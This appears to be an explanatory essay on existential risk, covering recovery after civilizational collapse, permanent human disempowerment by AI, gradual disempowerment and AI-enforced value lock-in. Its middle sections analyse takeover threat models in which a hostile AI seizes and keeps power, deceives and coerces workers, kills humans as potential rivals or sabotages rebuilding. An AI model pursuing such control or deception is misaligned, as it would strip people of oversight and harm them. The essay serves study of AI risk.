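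Unlike the Tasmanians, who had no writing, survivors today would have books, and in a nuclear war many of those books would be far from any target. What We Owe The Future counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power, though the data are incomplete. After a pandemic, nearly every library would still be standing.

However, a library helps only while somebody can read it and people have enough spare food to let a few of them study. A book can explain why steel needs the right amount of carbon, but a smith learns the craft partly by eye and by hand, from another smith. The counts of libraries are reliable, but rebuilding depends on how much of an industrial society people could reconstruct from those libraries, which nobody can measure.

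### Regaining industry

Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors would take it up again wherever the climate allowed. They would also inherit crops and livestock that the first farmers had to breed from wild species. The Industrial Revolution happened once, in Britain, and then spread. It might have been bound to happen somewhere, or it might have needed a rare combination of circumstances. By 1500 the peoples of the Americas had farmed for thousands of years without coming close to industrializing, and because of the European conquest it is impossible to know whether they eventually would have.

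A single case is weak evidence about *r*, but two scenarios show how much its value matters. If Britain's timing was typical, so that a farming world has an even chance of industrialising within 10,000 years, then *r* is about 1 in 14,000 per year, and the chance of regaining industry before a natural extinction is about 98 percent. If humanity was lucky, and only one farming world in ten would industrialise in that time, then *r* is about 1 in 95,000 per year. The median wait is then about 66,000 years, and the chance of regaining industry before a natural extinction is still 90 percent. Surviving books and machines would raise *r* in either case.

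These percentages depend on an assumed constant rate that no data support. The calculation also assumes that a second industrial revolution is physically possible with the resources left in the ground.

### Fuel and metals

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal, oil and gas. If survivors needed easily extracted fuel to build the machines that reach the rest, they might be unable to industrialise again. In that case *r* would be close to zero, regardless of what they had read.

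More fossil fuel remains in the ground than this worry suggests. According to What We Owe The Future, coal that could be mined from open pits held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, compared with the roughly 7,400 exajoules humanity got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of what the world got from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1850.

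These totals rest on geological surveys and historical statistics, so they are much more reliable than any forecast of how survivors would behave. They still have weaknesses. Companies have kept mining since 2010, survivors without ships could not use coal on another continent, and seams that are easy to reach with giant excavators may be hard to reach with picks. A Happier World concludes that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise if easy-to-reach coal ran out, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants soon.

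Coal may not be strictly necessary to rebuild industry. Argentina and Brazil industrialised at first mainly with hydropower, oil and gas. But they could buy turbines and steel from countries that had already industrialised with coal, and the survivors of a global collapse would have no such suppliers. Coal is hardest to replace as a source of the intense heat needed to make steel and cement. Charcoal can supply some of that heat where there are enough forests, but producing it takes land and labour.

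Metals are a smaller problem, because using them does not destroy them. A ruined city contains far more refined steel and copper than any early smelter produced, and survivors could melt it down. Phosphorus, which crops need, is harder to recover because much of what farmers spread on fields washes into rivers and the sea. Crushed bones can replace it on a small farm, but they could hardly supply a large industrial population.

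Coal depletion therefore seems to imply that recovery from one collapse would be seriously delayed, but not that it would be impossible. The argument against recovery is stronger if people burn more coal before the collapse, and stronger still if a rebuilt civilization uses up the rest and then collapses too.

### What past recoveries can show

People have recovered from disasters before. According to A Happier World, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population, and Europe's population was back to its earlier level two centuries later. Some economic historians think the plague sped up growth, because the survivors had more land each and their wages more than doubled over the following century. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 killed around 140,000 people, but a limited rail service was running within days, and by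 1955 the city had more inhabitants than before the war.

Rome's population took longer to recover. It peaked at about a million, shrank drastically in the fifth century, and did not exceed that number until the 1930s. The western empire never returned. Whether Rome recovered depends on whether recovery means regaining its population or restoring the Roman state. The twentieth-century city also owed much of its growth to industry that began elsewhere.

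All of these cases are imperfect guides to the aftermath of a global collapse. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it rebuild, and the plague left Europe's fields, tools and buildings intact. A Happier World reports that no collapse in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population. None of those collapses happened in a world that had already burned its most accessible fuels and where billions of people depended on distant factories for food.

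Comparing the survivors of a catastrophe with ancient populations has a similar flaw. If a catastrophe killed 99 percent of people, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC, when civilization was doing well. But What We Owe The Future cites Matthew van der Merwe's warning that growing to a given size is different from falling to it. A healthy six-year-old may weigh 20 kilograms, but an adult who fell to that weight would die.

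There are also reasons to think that the modern world would collapse more severely. In *Systemic Existential Risk*, Manheim suggests that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be inevitable. *The people's history of collapse*, an essay on Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, concludes from the historical literature that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. Both claims concern the likelihood and severity of collapse, and bear only indirectly on recovery.

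The historical record gives strong reason to doubt that survivors would give up, but much less support for any particular estimate of their chances. In a comment on the script from A Happier World, Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, said he thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A society could rebuild its steelworks and power stations under rulers far worse than today's.

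### When AI is the cause

If people use an AI system to design a virus, the survivors face the same problems with food and coal as after any other pandemic.

A hostile AI that was still running after the collapse would undermine the main reason for optimism, that scattered groups face separate dangers, because it could threaten every group for centuries. Rodriguez expects small bands of survivors to find one another by lighting fires on high ground, repairing radios and gathering near roads, water and abandoned cities, all of which would also show an AI where they were.

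In the model, such an AI increases *m*. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing all the survivors, and *r* is 1 in 14,000, their chance of ever regaining industry falls from 98 percent to about 6 percent. Even if books and leftover machines made recovery ten times faster, the chance would be only 41 percent. The AI could also prevent recovery without killing anyone, by wrecking each new power station and so holding *r* at zero.

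Today's AI systems would stop working if civilization truly collapsed. Only a self-sufficient AI, one with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without human labour, could keep people from rebuilding afterwards. If one did, the survivors' real problem would be that they had lost control of the world, and the evidence about coal and libraries would be of little use in judging their prospects.

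Other AI systems might help survivors rebuild. A language model on a solar-charged laptop could answer questions that would take days to research in a library. It could also translate a repair manual or suggest what was wrong with a sick goat. This would be most useful in the first few years, when people had to learn many skills before the stored food ran out. The laptop would eventually wear out, and a modern chip factory is among the last things a rebuilding society could construct. Survivors who relied on the laptop instead of training one another might be worse off when it broke. If AI had caused the collapse, they might also have good reason not to trust the model.

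A society that rebuilds may face the same danger again. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the question of whether the danger from AI is a problem that people solve once or one that returns with each more powerful successor. If it returns, a recovering society would again reach the point where things went wrong, perhaps sooner than the first time, because old research papers and machines would still be available.

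A collapse would be evidence about how dangerous today's level of technology is. What We Owe The Future gives the example of someone who is 90 percent confident that a civilization at this level has only a 1 percent chance of collapsing within a century, but who gives a 10 percent probability to a gloomier theory on which the chance is 40 percent. Overall, this person puts the chance of collapse at about 5 percent. If a collapse happens, the probability of the gloomier theory rises from 10 to 82 percent, because that theory made the collapse much more likely. The chance of a second collapse, once people have rebuilt, is then about 33 percent.

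MacAskill notes that more realistic starting beliefs would give a smaller jump. The example also leaves out what people might learn from the collapse. People who knew that AI had ruined their ancestors might be far more careful with it, or their rulers might build it anyway to gain the same advantages over rivals. Some models follow a civilization through several rounds of collapse and recovery.

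### Smaller harms that add up

AI could also bring down a civilization gradually, without a virus or a hostile machine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" route to existential catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt disaster, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative route, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time until an event triggers an unrecoverable collapse.

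The smaller disruptions include AI-generated propaganda, automated cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as social or ethical risks, separate from existential ones. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru differed from his own and were not "existentially serious". She argues that this division neglects how the smaller harms interact. Her account also departs from Ord's usage, since he applies the word "catastrophe" only to a single decisive event, not to a series of bad events that add up.

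A collapse might begin in a country where fake emergency warnings have become so common that people ignore the real ones. Hospitals and banks have spent their reserves repairing the damage from repeated cyberattacks. The electricity companies have let go the staff who knew how to run the grid by hand, because AI does it better. Then an ordinary storm, which would have caused about a week of disruption thirty years earlier, brings the grid down. Without power, payments and deliveries stop, so repair crews run short of fuel and parts. Half the crew members stay at home because they do not believe the official messages.

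In a case like this, the size of the final shock is a poor measure of the danger. An inquiry into the storm alone would miss most of the cause, and a safety test for a single disastrous act by one AI system would find nothing. Recovery might have become impossible years before the storm, when the last people who could run the grid by hand retired.

Sienicki and Sienicki give two reasons to find the account more plausible. If many essential institutions use the same AI models, they may fail at the same time. And the institutions that prevent disasters often organise recovery too, so whatever weakens a society's defences may also weaken its ability to recover.

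Kasirzadeh's argument about lost resilience explains why a modest shock could bring a society down, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, since they would still have soil, coal and libraries. For rebuilding to be impossible, the damage would also have to reach the things people rebuild with. For example, people might have stopped printing books, no longer know anyone who can farm without software, or trust each other too little to work together. Even then, the Tasmanian case suggests that the loss could last for thousands of years, but doesn't prove that it could be permanent.

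The harms would also have to build up faster than people repaired them, and societies do adapt. Kasirzadeh sets aside how to determine the critical thresholds, so readers cannot yet use her account to judge how close a particular society is to one.

Rodriguez's estimate of recovery relies on subsistence farmers, and on a few years in which other people learn from them and from books. Those resources exist now, but there might be fewer of them after several more decades of handing practical work to machines. A forecast that assumed today's skills would then be too hopeful.

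## Permanent loss of human control to AI

People who hand their practical work to machines may find it harder to rebuild after a collapse, and they may lose control of civilization even if it never collapses. Disempowerment is permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic way of getting that influence back.

Ordinary delegation meets neither condition. A city council that lets an AI system time its traffic lights still decides what the lights are for, and if buses start running late, it can change the instructions or go back to fixed timers. One condition can also be met without the other. If an AI system seized a country's power grid and engineers won it back a month later by cutting cables, the loss of control would have been temporary. If the council dismissed every engineer who understood the lights, the system might go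 on obeying it for years, but the council would have no way to regain control if the system stopped obeying.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because people cannot get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. The rich and healthy people in the handover case are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

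One can have power over people without disempowering them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. An AI system might be like the coach if people had freely put it in charge of something and could dismiss it. Permanent disempowerment is closest to being disenfranchised forever. A dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI would not count, since a human would still be shaping civilization.

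### Why a takeover might last for ever

AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an introduction to AI risk for general readers, gives the usual argument that an AI takeover would be permanent. Survivors of a pandemic or an earthquake are free to rebuild, but an AI that had taken over would keep shaping the world for its own ends, and might attack a bridge because people had repaired it.

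Human tyrants also defend their position, and they still lose it. They die, their heirs want different things, foreign armies invade, or their subjects refuse to work and fight for them. An AI that had seized effectively all power would keep it for good only if none of this could happen to it, which takes four premises:

1. The AI, or successors with the same goals, can keep running indefinitely.
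2. Its goals always give it a reason to stay in control.
3. No rival can overthrow it.
4. It does not need people's work.

AISafety.info calls permanence an inherent feature of an AI taking control for its own long-term purposes. That is true partly by definition, because "long-term purposes" already includes the premise about goals. As an illustration, if each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 41 percent. They are probably not independent, since a more capable AI would be more likely to satisfy all of them, so under the same assumption the combined chance could be closer to 80 percent.

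### Lasting power and lasting goals

An AI's software does not age and can be copied exactly, but the machines it runs on wear out. In a January 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, writes that to survive, an AI would have to keep repairing and replacing its chips, buildings and power lines. It would also need new materials when the old sources ran out, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

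Humans could lose power permanently even if no particular AI kept it, as long as humans never regained it. An AI that wanted its goals to last would have to make sure that any more capable successor it built shared them, which is the problem its human developers had failed to solve. If the AI failed too, a successor with other goals could replace it, and humans would still not be in control. Vladimir Nesov suggests in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that the first AI systems to match humans might take this danger seriously enough to try to stop anyone from building anything smarter.

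A regime with a small but constant risk of falling is unlikely to last forever. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the regime has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years and is almost certain to fall within a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep its yearly risk below about 0.7 in a million. But if it kept finding and removing its weak points, so that the 1 percent risk shrank by a tenth each century, it would probably never fall, for the same reason that humanity has good odds of surviving if existential risk keeps shrinking.

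According to Bales, the standard reason to expect an AI to want to keep control for that long is that money, computing power and energy help with almost any goal, and more of them usually helps more. But he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. For example, an AI whose only goal was to win a contract by Friday might seize a data centre to do it, but have no use for it afterwards.

However, the AI systems that take over might not be typical. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover, because much of what it cares about would be over by the time it won, and more reason to accept a deal with humans. If so, the systems that seize power would tend to have long-term goals, which makes the premise about goals more plausible for them than for AI in general. This does not make a takeover more likely, and Bales concludes that the most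 radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, the case for which is still speculative.

### Rivals

According to AISafety.info, one reason an AI might kill everyone after it has won control is that people might build another powerful AI that could rival it.

If several AI systems took power together, they might later come into conflict. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might find human allies useful for a while, and Bales suggests that systems which cared about human flourishing could set up safeguards to protect people from those that did not. But rivalry could also make things worse, because with many rogue systems, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for example with a pandemic. Systems in an industrial race might also conclude that they could not spare land and energy for humans.

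An AI that overthrew the first one would have no particular reason to return power to humans. The premise about rivals can therefore be weaker. Humans stay disempowered as long as no rival willing to restore their power ever wins.

### AI that does not need people

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI would destroy itself by killing all humans, because it runs on electricity from a grid whose power plants need human staff.

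Cotra considers AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need chips, power, factories, and robots to build and repair it all. Being intelligent enough to do these jobs isn't sufficient. If people were still running the power stations by hand when they died, even a brilliant AI might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed.

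In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within 10 years. Lee gives this less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about why humanoid robots are still not very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is software. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots, so better AI could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, while a robot that dances well may crush what it picks up. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts.

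Lee's strongest evidence is the slow spread of simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at a university, which were little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects the reasons are repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects that making 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

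Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extend the trend if production of good robots were doubling every year. Suppose factories make 10,000 this year and double their output annually. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, and they will pass 100 million during the fourteenth. About 5 million will be running in the tenth year if each robot lasts a year, but only about 100,000 if each lasts a week. With these invented figures, making robots last a year instead of a week increases the number running by as much as five or six years of growth would, which supports Lee's emphasis on repairs. For Cotra's forecast to come true through robots alone, production would have to grow faster than this, or AI would have to manage with fewer robots than Lee expects.

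Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that chip supply already limits AI companies, so they have a strong incentive to train AI on this work. A sufficiently general AI could also do an unfamiliar job badly at first and learn from its mistakes, as a person would.

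AI might also not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent system could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades. Nothing comparable exists to base an estimate on. Someone who takes this possibility seriously will have a shorter forecast, regardless of progress on robot hands.

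Cotra's and Lee's forecasts are both personal judgements, but they largely agree on what would change their minds. Cotra wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many robots factories make, and a count of how many people the AI industry could lose without affecting the AI systems. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their price and how easily people can repair them. He expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and leave the rest to a person, so a boom in humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong.

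### Human leverage before self-sufficiency

As long as AI depends on human labor, people can threaten to stop working. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If enough of them refused to mine, repair cables or run power stations, a hostile AI would eventually shut down.

AI systems' dependence on human labour would give people less leverage than it seems to. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, yet kept control of them for generations. Cotra accepts that AI systems could likewise take and keep firm control of the world while they still needed humans for physical work. They could pay some workers, threaten others and deceive the rest about the purpose of the work. A general strike would also badly harm the strikers, because the power stations that supply data centres also supply hospitals.

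Much depends on how many people the AI needs. If one person in a million were willing to work for it, it would have about 8,000 helpers, which would be enough if it needed 1,000 people but far too few if it needed 10 million. In the debate with Lee, Cotra described an AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, if people put up with it, which he hopes they would not. But he thinks it would take far more than a few thousand workers, because jobs such as working in a Chilean mine or climbing telephone poles are so spread out.

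An AI that held power while it still needed people could spend that time building robots to replace them. It would have to replace all the workers it needed before it could wipe out humanity and survive. It could keep humanity powerless without replacing them all, but only if enough workers obeyed it forever, and many human rulers have fallen because the people they relied on stopped obeying.

### Losing control gradually

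People might also lose control without anyone seizing it, as Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. David Duvenaud, a co-author, explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours how people's influence over economies, states and cultures could weaken even if AI systems faithfully did what their operators told them.

Companies need workers, and workers' wages let them decide as customers what companies produce. Economists often argue that there will always be some wage at which it pays to employ a person. Duvenaud answers that hiring people might not be worth the trouble at any wage, much as companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour even if it were legal. Once machines performed surgery more safely than people, a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would look reckless. Investors would then see little point in paying to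 educate people. This could happen even if no company wanted it, because a company that kept its human staff out of kindness would lose business to one that did not.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. If machines did the work, citizens might live on payments from the government, with plenty of time and a strong reason to campaign for more. They would be an expense and a source of instability for the government, and countries that gave citizens less say might outcompete others.

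Culture is the hardest of the three to describe precisely. In the past, groups whose beliefs harmed them enough tended to shrink or lose out to their neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. Wealth and a shared global culture have weakened that check. AI systems could soon produce much of what people read and watch, and pass ideas among themselves. One of those ideas might be that spending so much on old-fashioned humans is selfish when the same resources could support millions of more deserving digital minds.

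As these changes accumulate, they become harder to reverse, because people normally use one source of influence to repair another. Voters make the government regulate companies, and workers strike against a government that ignores voters. People without jobs cannot strike. They also depend more on the state, since a worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, while someone who lives on dividends or benefits has no wages to rebuild from. People might lose the ability to reverse these changes while elections are still held on schedule.

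Governments could also lose the skills to plan without AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep moving their experts from long-term planning to the latest emergency. Eventually they have so few planners left that they are unwilling to pay to rebuild the staff, and they leave the decisions to AI. In the paper's simulations, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures come from a theoretical model and are very weak evidence about real governments. The loss also may not be permanent, because a government that saw the danger could decide to pay to rebuild its staff.

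Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that all humans would lose power this way. People would still own companies and land, AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Most people might lose their influence, but if AI did what it was told, the owners and officials giving the orders would keep theirs. Davidson guesses that a world where AI is aligned but every human ends up powerless is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power in human hands or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might be wise, just as it is wise not to let a 10-year-old make big decisions. He also argues that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond.

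Rulers can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. A president who signed whatever her AI advisers drafted, because nobody could check it any more, might be in a similar position. But English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. The comparison is therefore better evidence that rulers can become figureheads than that they would let it happen without a fight.

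Duvenaud regards honest AI advisers as the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why they might not be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, because no country can stop it alone. Governments may also deny citizens AI that would help them organise against the government. He thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening followed by something faster, such as a coup.

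The gradual route explains how people could lose influence better than why they would never regain it. Economic competition is not a deliberate effort to prevent reform. If the process ended with AI systems that would resist any attempt to reverse it, the argument about takeovers would apply. Without such systems, the loss would be permanent only if people remained unable to act together forever, and nobody has shown that they would.

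### Most people have little power already

Some people doubt that gradual disempowerment would change much for the average person. Someone with an ordinary job has never decided an election or changed a market price, and she hears about new technology when it reaches the shops. Bankers and officials she will never meet decide whether she can afford a house. She may still be happy, because she cares more about her family and friends than about influencing the course of civilization. It isn't obvious why she should mind if AI systems replaced those bankers and officials, especially if the AI systems did a better job.

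Small amounts of influence add up. Thirty million voters who each have almost no say can remove a government together. After a permanent disempowerment, they would be unable to change anything even if they all voted the same way, went on strike and joined boycotts.

Duvenaud concedes that people's control over their governments is already weak. He thinks their real protection is that governments need them, and told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

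Nesov's essay suggests that being useful can also be harmful. Farm animals suffer because people want something from them, and a very advanced AI would want nothing from humans, so it would not have that reason to mistreat them. The history of slavery supports his point, and it also suggests that being needed helped people mostly where free and educated workers produced more than frightened ones.

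Humans who were no longer useful would be safer from exploitation, but their treatment would depend on how much those in charge happened to care about them. The average person might not notice this dependence for years, but would notice it if those in charge stopped caring, because no one could then do anything about it.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. This guess combines three causes of death.

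| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry expands over the Earth | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI has a motive to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

If the three are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 percent, which is close to his rounded figure. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average death toll, which is also based entirely on guesses, is roughly half of humanity, or 4 billion people.

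Greenblatt thinks an AI that did not care about humans at all would let its industrial expansion kill them, for example by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and materials. But he expects that keeping humans alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for humans might be enough for it to keep them alive. Such slight concern might not be enough if the AI was in a great hurry, or was racing other AIs that it could not reach an agreement with.

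One reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued human survival might value an extra galaxy more, and so not spare the Earth. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that small share of resources, and that people often act this way. Even people who think mostly in terms of total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

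The dispute is about whether an AI with some concern for humans would set aside a small share of its resources for them or always prefer to use those resources for something else. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the answer could change the death toll by billions. Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreement about this should change what people do now, since humans would be disempowered either way.

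### A comfortable life with a tiny share

Nesov thinks AI would probably leave humanity alive and comfortable, with a tiny share of the universe's resources. He expects AI systems trained on human writing to care about people at least a little, perhaps as much as people would care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses that was very easy to save. With superintelligent help, humans could live as well as their share of matter and energy allowed.

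Nesov considers it a huge loss if humanity survives under AI rule with only a tiny share of the reachable universe. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach of a civilization that sets out from Earth, and humans are the only known candidates to settle them. Even a billionth of that would be four galaxies, or 50 stars for every person alive today, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. But people who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the ruling AI systems would never have the resources to do it, and in the very distant future their civilization would run out of energy sooner or have to shrink. Nesov argues that humanity could keep far more by waiting, even for a thousand years, before building such systems.

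Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how much value the other galaxies would have added. If value rises in proportion to resources, and the AI does nothing worthwhile with its share, humanity loses 99.9999999 percent of the possible value. If value rises only with the logarithm of the number of stars, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, the loss is about 44 percent. Someone who thinks a few billion good lives around one star are enough may think that losing the other galaxies hardly matters. On any of these views, the loss is smaller if the AI fills its share with minds whose lives go well.

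People who value self-government for its own sake would see its loss as a harm even if humans had all the galaxies they could use. Humans' comfort would also be insecure. A commenter on Nesov's essay called the arrangement a very fragile equilibrium: if AI systems valued people slightly less relative to other uses of the same resources, humans would die out, and if they valued them slightly more, humans would share real power. Nesov replied that sufficiently competent AI systems could keep their values from drifting, so even a minimal concern for humans would last indefinitely, but humans would have no way to enforce this.

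## Values and institutions that can no longer be changed

The comfortable future that Nesov describes depends on AI rulers always caring a little about people. Humans who kept control of AI might also want their own values or laws to last forever. No government has ever managed this, but some researchers think advanced AI could keep a constitution in force for millions of years.

### What counts as lock-in

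*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the best definition of lock-in that MacAskill knows of. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Suppose that before a world war, democracy, monarchy, theocracy and one-party rule each have a 25 percent chance of becoming the world's lasting form of government. If one side's victory raises the chance of one-party rule to 97 percent, the war has locked it in, even if one-party rule takes another century to reach every country.

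The probabilities in this definition are what an observer would predict after watching millions of civilizations like ours, while still being unable to foresee things like the weather. They are not anyone's current opinion. A historian who found a secret clause in a peace treaty might become much surer of the outcome, but the lock-in would have happened when the treaty took effect.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially concerned about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt a wide range of values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for a period that eventually ends, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects how valuable the future is.

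The definition includes human extinction and a world in which settlers leave for space in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. A locked-in society can keep changing, as in MacAskill's example of one that swings between boom and bust for ever.

Ord, by contrast, used the term for a situation in which key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who might make the change and what options they have. For example, if a government builds an AI that dislikes changing a certain law, it is hard to say whether the AI is unable to repeal the law or only unwilling. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a leader who rashly fixes his current opinions in place the same as a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already thought hard about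 the alternatives.

### Values and institutions can come apart

An institution can last even after its creators stop supporting it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that if two countries programmed their automated armies to obey a treaty, it could remain in force indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

Values can also outlast institutions. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites historical research tracing present-day differences in values to events whose institutional cause disappeared long ago. It describes values and institutions as a joint equilibrium in which each helps the other persist.

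Changing institutions can change people's values, and vice versa. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the American government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890, as Moorhouse and MacAskill recount in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A government that fixed its laws permanently would probably also slow changes in people's values, but might not stop them.

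MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values last than whether a particular ruler or regime does. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". MacAskill thinks the American founders may have achieved something like this for their values. Those values have survived in a modified but recognisable form, and they could last far longer if the United States led AI development and built them into AI-enforced institutions.

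### Why earlier regimes did not last

Many rulers wanted to keep their societies as they were. Finnveden and colleagues give mostly the same reasons for these rulers' failure as Holden Karnofsky does in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

| Source of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers age and die | Succession changed Soviet and Chinese communism more than anything else, according to the economist Bryan Caplan | A cure for ageing, or AI rulers |
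| Foreign powers invade | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or territory that is very hard to attack |
| Soldiers and officials change sides | Military coups | Loyal AI in the army and police |
| New technology spreads new ideas | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The end of major inventions, or a ruler too strong for any invention to unseat |
| Natural disasters destroy food supplies | Volcanic dust blocks out the sun | AI that runs on stored or nuclear energy |

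Karnofsky thinks technology is least likely to remove competition between societies, because governments with very advanced technology could still attack one another.

### How AI could enforce a constitution

MacAskill imagines a government that already dominates the world, has artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

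The government would start by building an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. A written text would not be enough, because nobody can ask its drafters what they would have thought about later inventions. An AI could spend years discussing unusual cases with the drafters, then apply what it learned long after they died. If engineers learned to copy a human brain in software, the government could even keep the drafters' minds and consult them.

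Nobody yet knows how to give an AI goals this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think the government could need to solve only an easier version of the problem than AI companies face. Its systems would only have to be about as capable as people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant government could ban competing systems that would otherwise outperform them.

The government would then give the AI power to enforce the constitution. Robot soldiers and police would obey the constitution, ask the main AI about unclear cases, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. A general strike would achieve nothing because the government would not depend on human workers.

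In the extreme case, the government could assign each person an AI that watches them all the time. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continues for another ten years, the yearly cost per person would be about $300 to $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant government would need to go so far. It might have to watch closely only for weapons of mass destruction, rival powers, and people trying to leave for space.

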